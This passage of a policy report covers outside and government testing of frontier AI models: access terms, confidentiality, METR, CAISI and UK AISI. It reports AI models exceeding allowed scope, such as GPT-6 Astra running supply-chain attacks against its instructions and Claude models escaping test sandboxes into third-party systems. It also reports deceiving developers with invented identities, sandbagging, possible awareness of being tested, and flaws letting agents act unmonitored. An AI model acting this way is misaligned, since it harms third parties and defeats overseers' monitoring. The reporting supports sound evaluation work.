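| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys | Security assessment before access begins |
| Access that outlasts the project | Credentials that expire automatically | End date and termination procedure |

The report's table of controls has no row for the seventh risk, model manipulation. This omission is strange because Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

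The Access–Risk Matrix rates eight kinds of access against each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the harm. Model theft gets this rating only for reading a model's internals. Accidental exposure gets it for reading internals, seeing training data and seeing evaluation results, so a company that guards only against theft would miss much of the risk.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and most of their examples come from fields other than model evaluation. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If every recipient gets an identical file, a leaked copy does not show who leaked it, so a contract that forbids leaks is hard to enforce.

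### The clauses that matter

A confidentiality clause is only useful if the evaluator can keep secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains how one evaluator tries to. METR sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model may see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or confirming that METR does not have access to a particular model, which helps outsiders work out which models it can access.

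The policy also allows METR's staff to give opinions on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. This protects METR's partners, but it means some of the best-informed people outside the companies say less in public than they know.

Permitted-use clauses limit what evaluators may do with their access. Besides a ban on distillation, companies have discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If this applies only to individuals, an evaluation organisation can assign different people to each company. Applying it to whole organisations would prevent any of them from comparing several companies from the inside, and experienced evaluators are scarce.

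Termination clauses have to end the evaluator's access while keeping her duty of confidentiality in force. If the contract also requires her to destroy her data, including transcripts, she cannot defend a finding that the company later disputes. The two sides could leave a sealed copy with someone they both trust.

The value of any clause depends on whether a court can enforce it. A British evaluator and an American company can agree on whose law applies and which courts will hear a dispute. But if the company wins damages in one country and the evaluator's money is in another, the company may need a court in the second country to recognise the judgment. A non-profit with little money may be unable to pay a large award, and a court can't undo the disclosure once a rival has learned a secret.

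### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple condition shows how contracts and future access work together. It is an illustration, not a measured law. A breach is deterred when

$$G < p\,(D + V)$$

where $G$ is what the evaluator would gain from the breach, $p$ the chance that the company detects it and traces it to her, $D$ the penalty a court could actually enforce, and $V$ the value of future access.

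Suppose a rival company offers an evaluator $500,000 for a description of a training method. She faces a 40% chance of exposure, an enforceable penalty of $1 million, and the loss of future work worth $2 million to her. The second row of the table removes the penalty, and the last two raise the offer as well:

| Case | $G$ | $p$ | $D$ | $V$ | $p(D+V)$ | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and future access | $0.5m | 40% | $1m | $2m | $1.2m | Yes |
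| No enforceable contract | $0.5m | 40% | 0 | $2m | $0.8m | Yes |
| Larger offer | $1m | 40% | 0 | $2m | $0.8m | No |
| Very large offer, certain exposure | $5m | 100% | 0 | $2m | $2m | No |

With these numbers, the hope of future work is enough to protect a modest secret without a court. It is not enough when the secret is worth more than the relationship, and in the last case even perfect detection doesn't help. This is a particular problem if one party is a state, which may gain a great deal and may not be subject to any court.

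A company can raise $p$ by limiting who learns each secret, as METR's policy does, because a leak then has fewer possible sources. It can raise $D$ with a contract, but only up to what the evaluator can pay. $V$ is less reliable because it shrinks as a relationship nears its end, so an evaluator who plans to retire next month has little future access to lose.

The condition also assumes that the person who gains from a breach bears the loss. If a METR employee took a secret to a new job at a rival, he would get the higher salary while METR lost the access. Companies therefore have reason to want confidentiality agreements with individual evaluators as well as with their employers. Above all, the condition covers only deliberate breaches. For accidents, such as exposing a password by mistake, a penalty can at most make people more careful.

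### Who counts as independent

METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the Forum now has 12 member organisations. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, including rules on conflicts of interest.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) says he thinks the rules are too weak. He reads the standard's employment check as missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Donors to evaluation organisations can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how these gaps might combine, he imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is assessing and, during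 the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary.

His other main objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. That is probably true of any standard for evaluators, because the company decides whom to invite. The gaps on job offers and donors would be easier to close, since the Forum could require evaluators to disclose both.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), an earlier post, describes the field's overlapping careers and funders. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are common in a small field and don't prove that anyone softened a finding. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's R&D chapter is some evidence that the companies haven't captured METR, but an outsider has no good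 way to tell how much harsher the review might have been.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, goes further on some points. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says companies should bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. This last condition could reduce the pressure on any single evaluator, since a company would find it more awkward to drop one critic while others remained to report it. According to Reuters, the letter also calls for protection from retaliation.

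### The price of a return visit

METR depends heavily on working repeatedly with the same AI companies. In the spring of 2026, it published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, according to METR. During the same months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study AI agents used inside the companies, as part of the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

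Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

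The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a near-final draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. But METR also made several concessions:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it approved the release of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their confidential information. METR noted this publicly only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
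- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way, but it stands by its conclusions.

The silent exit is probably the most serious of these concessions. Because the private reports came before the approvals, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment and then left, and readers cannot know whether a fifth company did so. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published results would make the industry look safer than it really was. But without the option to leave, some of the four participants might never have joined, and readers would have learned nothing about them.

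The concern is that METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but an uncertain claim can still be worth publishing with a warning.

The illustration above helps explain this caution. If a harsh finding raises the chance of losing access worth $2 million by 20 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. Making future access more valuable protects the company's secrets better, but it also increases what the evaluator can expect to lose by publishing criticism. The company faces less pressure because it can usually find another evaluator. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 according to ITPro, does not need an invitation from the company. Court cases are therefore useful for examining subjects that evaluators may be reluctant to raise, though they usually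 come after something has gone wrong.

### Who controls the text

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened, according to one person.

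Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, but that those it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Its access tiers, announced a week later, make the same distinction. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose major redactions.

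The terms in use during 2026 varied considerably:

| Evaluation | Company's control over publication | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, February–March | Each company controlled its own confidential information | Yes, but METR did so only if it judged them highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Broad public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
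| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The July–August exercise examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Keeping the details of an open security hole private is sensible, but it is harder to see why the evaluators could not even say that OpenAI had removed something.

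Apollo's later terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in this respect, but they still let OpenAI withhold information in the first place for several reasons. Mother Jones lists technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. All three can be legitimate, but an outsider cannot easily tell when a company is applying them too broadly.

Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but they cause more trouble here because the facts needed to judge a model's risk can also be trade secrets. If the company alone decides what is confidential, a right to redact can have much the same effect as a right to approve publication. A contract could require disputed passages to go to a neutral reviewer who sees the unredacted text and the company's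 reasons for redacting it.

The public investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that companies can influence a report beyond formal redactions. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from confidential information. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

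### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

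Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing any. All three believed the stated reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI gives a different account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone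 for doing so. OpenAI declined to discuss the case further.

Without the evidence, outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely, since it named METR as one of its four assessors in November.

The effect on other employees may last longer. In their letter, the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). An employer can dismiss someone much faster than it can win a lawsuit against an evaluator, so a vague confidentiality rule may deter staff from speaking more than it deters outsiders. OpenAI and an evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing which employees may share what, and through which channel. An employee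 who followed the agreement could then cite it in a dispute, and the company would have a clearer case against someone who ignored it.

### When the evaluator's own security fails

METR published its confidentiality policy on 17 February 2026. The following month, attackers stole one of its API keys. One of METR's researchers had put the key on a personal cloud server, in an app written largely by AI, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. The attackers found the site and got the key by asking an AI agent running there. Over three weeks they used up credits worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026).

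The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing that the extra traffic did not stand out. METR and the model's developer both contributed to the size of the loss. METR's researcher had left the key exposed, and the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on keys of this type. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the stolen usage cost METR nothing directly.

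In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began searching METR's public systems for weaknesses. At the time, a public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the database by mistake. METR took down the site's query feature when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid the researcher a bounty. METR believes the attackers never discovered how to exploit the bug.

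METR had taken security more seriously than many small organisations would. It had passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, which checks whether security controls are suitably designed on a particular date, but not whether people follow them in the months afterwards. Hurel and colleagues propose assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, which would have the same limitation unless the company repeated the assessment. After the incidents, METR hired a head of security, expanded its monitoring and tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal equipment.

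A contract should also specify who pays if a test harms a third party. In 2026, Claude models got out of misconfigured cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations. METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in its own evaluations.

A developer and an evaluator can agree in advance how to split the costs if a model under test accidentally enters another organisation's systems. Both may be partly at fault, for example if the developer supplied a model that ignored its instructions and the evaluator left the test connected to the internet. Their agreement doesn't bind the affected organisation, which could sue either of them. A small non-profit evaluator might therefore need insurance, or a promise from the developer to cover the damages. A general suspension after an accident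 also interrupts the work of evaluators who did nothing wrong, so each evaluator has an interest in the others' security.

### Researchers without a contract

Many researchers have no agreement with an AI company beyond the terms of service that every customer accepts. If those terms forbid trying to bypass safeguards, a researcher who tests the safeguards risks losing her account or being sued. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith and follow published rules.

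Suppose a researcher values publishing a safety flaw at $5,000 but thinks there is a 2% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $500,000. The expected cost is $10,000, so she stays silent, even though the company would very probably have left her alone. A credible promise not to sue removes most of that cost without making it any safer to steal from the company.

Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers and safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research among their contract terms, along with a duty to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. But they designed their controls for evaluators who already have a contract or a memorandum of understanding. To help anyone else, a company would have to promise these protections publicly and define good faith clearly enough that a researcher could tell in advance whether her project qualified. Otherwise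 someone running a distillation campaign might claim to be a researcher, and an honest researcher might still be afraid to begin.

Companies can also vet researchers. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved security researchers use more permissive models. This gives the company more confidence about who is testing its systems, but the programme covers only cybersecurity, and OpenAI chooses the participants. A public safe harbour would also protect people the company would not have approved. It would not give them deeper access to the model, and the company's promise would not bind a prosecutor or another business harmed by the research. Only legislation could protect researchers from legal action by those parties.

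## United States government testing before release

The United States government, like private evaluators, tests unreleased AI models mainly by agreement with the companies that build them. Unlike private evaluators, it can also use classified knowledge and, if agreement fails, legal powers. Its model-testing body, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In June, President Donald Trump ordered a further scheme to test models' hacking abilities. It gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

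### From two companies to five

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration gave it its current name in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still examines whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons.

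On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic now provide more access or less. Tom's Hardware counts every major American frontier laboratory as taking part, but the five companies with agreements do not include Meta or Nvidia, which also develop advanced models.

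Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. This is a plausible reason to sign an agreement, since companies cannot easily hire people who know what the government's weapons specialists know.

### What CAISI receives and does

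The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and carry out other research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking exercises but refuses nine out of ten requests. The public version would solve about six, so a tester who saw only that version would badly underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do. The public version also needs testing because it is the only one most attackers will have.

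Versions without refusal training belong to AL1, the lowest of the three levels on Charnock and colleagues' scale. CAISI may well get more access than that from some companies, but its announcement mentions neither fine-tuning nor access to activations. Whether CAISI is allowed to train the models it receives matters a good deal, because fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model Cedar and removing refusals would not have.

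Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This gives CAISI, a small testing body, access to outside specialists. For instance, CAISI's own staff can measure how many steps of a weapons procedure a model gets right, while someone from a defence or energy agency may know which steps prevent people from completing it.

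The agreements also provide for information-sharing, which CAISI says drives "voluntary product improvements". So a developer that learns of a weakness can fix it before release, but the announcement does not describe any requirement to do so.

If CAISI did all 40 evaluations after signing the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because an evaluation could be a few days of automated questions or a month of expert work, and the announcement does not include durations or results. The total may also include CAISI's tests of Chinese models and its joint work with Britain.

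### Who runs the model during a test

CAISI did not say in its announcement whether it sends prompts to the companies' servers through an API or runs the models on government machines. If it uses an API, it faces the usual doubts about which model is answering and who can read its prompts. If it runs the models on government machines, nobody outside the government sees the prompts, and CAISI staff could examine the models' internals. But the government would then have to protect the weights itself, and its machines would become a target for foreign spies.

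The agreements support testing in classified environments, and testers would not send secret questions over the internet to an ordinary commercial server. This does not prove that CAISI holds the weights, because a company can also run its own model inside a classified network, and OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. CAISI might therefore use an ordinary API for most tests and a cleared system for the most sensitive ones. A secure enclave could eventually offer another option, which is presumably part of the reason CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined.

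### The classified test for hacking abilities

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for using it.

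The order sets out three things that a developer would be able to do:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's abilities with a classified threshold.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must accept suitable conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
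3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order requires the departments to consult several bodies, including NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, but it does not mention CAISI. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked during a test would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on other laws.

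Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the 20 considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, or about 64 working days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Testers probably have to test somewhat less deeply in the shorter window, though they can make up some of the time by writing their tests in advance.

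Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration finished the framework by its deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day.

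Five weeks later the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to its text. Secrecy is easy to defend for the test questions but much harder to justify for the rules for taking part.

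### How voluntary the testing is

Under the order, the testing provisions cannot be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to press reports.

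The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is progressive and openly hostile to Trump, and Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they represent a single critic's view. Still, OpenAI's statement supports the article's central point that the government influenced when the public got a model. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it does not show that Anthropic had refused a test. Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI by May, so cooperating with the testers did not protect it from export controls.

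A rough calculation shows how such powers can make a voluntary test hard to refuse. Let $r$ be what a new model would earn per day, $w$ the number of days the test delays it, $C$ the cost of having the government restrict the model, and $\Delta q$ the increase in the chance of a restriction if the company refuses the test. The company does better to cooperate when

$$\Delta q > \frac{w\,r}{C}$$

Suppose the model would earn $10 million a day and a restriction would cost $1 billion. A 30-day delay costs $300 million, so the company should agree to the delay if refusing would raise the risk of a restriction by more than 30 percentage points. With a 90-day delay, the threshold is 90 points, and a company might well refuse. In practice the delay may cost less, because a company can use the same weeks for its own final checks.

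Some members of Congress would rather have an explicit obligation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms, which differ from the existing arrangements as follows:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order | Proposed American AI Security Act |
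|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | CAISI, with testers from other agencies | NSA director decides which models qualify | NSA, under Commerce Department rules |
| Subject | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Hacking abilities | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks |
| Time | Not given in the May announcement | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
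| May the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on release | Voluntary improvements | No licence required | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

Developers would also have to tell the NSA about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, and submit to a new review after any substantial modification. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would also allow untested models to be released whenever the NSA had too few staff to review them in time. Someone who spends 30 days on each model can review only about 12 a year.

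### What the government adds

Gottheimer, who is promoting a bill, says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about clearances. METR can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, but the NSA may also know which flaws foreign hackers have already found, and so whether the model would give them anything new.

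A government tester is also harder to replace than a private one, because an AI company has only one national government. CAISI is supposed to be the government's main contact with industry for testing commercial AI, so a company that dropped CAISI would still have to deal with the departments CAISI advises. CAISI should therefore be less afraid than METR of losing access. But its staff, unlike METR's, can come under pressure from senior officials.

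The clearest difference between government testing and METR's is legal force. If METR finds a dangerous weakness and the company ignores it, METR can at most publish what its contract allows. The government can take a model off the market, as the June events showed. Outsiders did not see the evidence, so they cannot judge whether it used that power wisely.

### Politics and missing checks

CAISI had no permanent legal basis when it announced the new agreements in May, so a later administration could rename it again, change its priorities or close it. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and even if enacted, such a law would make CAISI more secure without necessarily requiring companies to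 cooperate. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models. The law firm was unsure what could pass with Democrats controlling Congress and a Republican in the White House.

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. According to press reports, White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. Concern about a tester's former employer is reasonable, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

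Such disputes make secret tests harder to trust. If the NSA put Anthropic's next model above the threshold and a rival's below it, the public could not tell whether the models differed or the government was punishing a critic. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His worry extends to the choice of trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

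The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking.

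Publishing more results would help somewhat. The government could disclose how many models it had tested, how long each test took and how often a developer changed something as a result, without revealing the test questions. Outsiders still could not repeat a test on a version without safeguards, because only the company and the government have that version. They would have to judge the testers by their record, which would take years to build under public rules.

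## Governments testing models built in another country

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so the models that UK AISI most wants to test belong to American companies. The institute has no legal power over those companies and relies on their consent. In 2026 it turned out to need the American government's tolerance as well. In September it did not get early access to at least one important model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. British ministers said in October that early access would continue but would not promise that it would last.

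Other governments can test models in ways that depend less on goodwill. The European Union's own law gives it the right to examine models on its market. Any government can also test a model whose developer has published the weights, as several Chinese developers have.

### How Britain got access

The British government set up UK AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where developers and governments agreed to cooperate on testing. In February 2024, UK AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release and had taken on 23 researchers since October. Two months later it signed an agreement with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and share findings, staff and access to models. American officials therefore helped Britain get access at first. The two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet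 that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

The companies were not legally required to allow this testing, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Companies benefit because they get security testing they would normally pay for. For example, OpenAI reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way to hijack the agent could take over the session about half the time.

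UK AISI has roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They share their results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

For tests of hacking ability, UK AISI receives models without their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block hacking. OpenAI says that in one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI disabled the classifiers and gave the model live internet access to match what a human attacker would have. Testing without filters belongs to AL1, the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale. UK AISI has also studied a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and its staff attack the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own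 agents.

### What the tests found

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of cybersecurity exercise. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a cyber range, a model has to attack a simulated network by completing many steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

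A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, so this result is harder to attribute to chance.

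The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given initial access. The score also depends on how many tokens the model can use. UK AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September to see whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions. The test ran entirely in simulation with the classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts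 to argue against accurate security reviews. It occasionally completed such attacks even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked, so they never got that reply, which may explain part of the difference between the models. UK AISI's own main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

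On 1 December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a research company with properly secured computers and no planted route for an attacker. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Range | Completed attempts that succeeded |
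|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the Zero Energy run counts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

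The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or better tools could raise the score. It would be a poor guide to the danger for a real company, because the test range had no security team to respond, one of Windows' main protections was switched off, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that UK AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

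These results are useful to Britain. On the day UK AISI published them, the country's National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A government that had to wait for the companies' own reports could still give such a warning, but it would depend on the companies' tests and what they chose to publish.

### The break in access

In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the controls to a warning from an Amazon researcher, which reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The researcher had found a way around the safeguards, or "jailbreak", that might let attackers use Fable 5.

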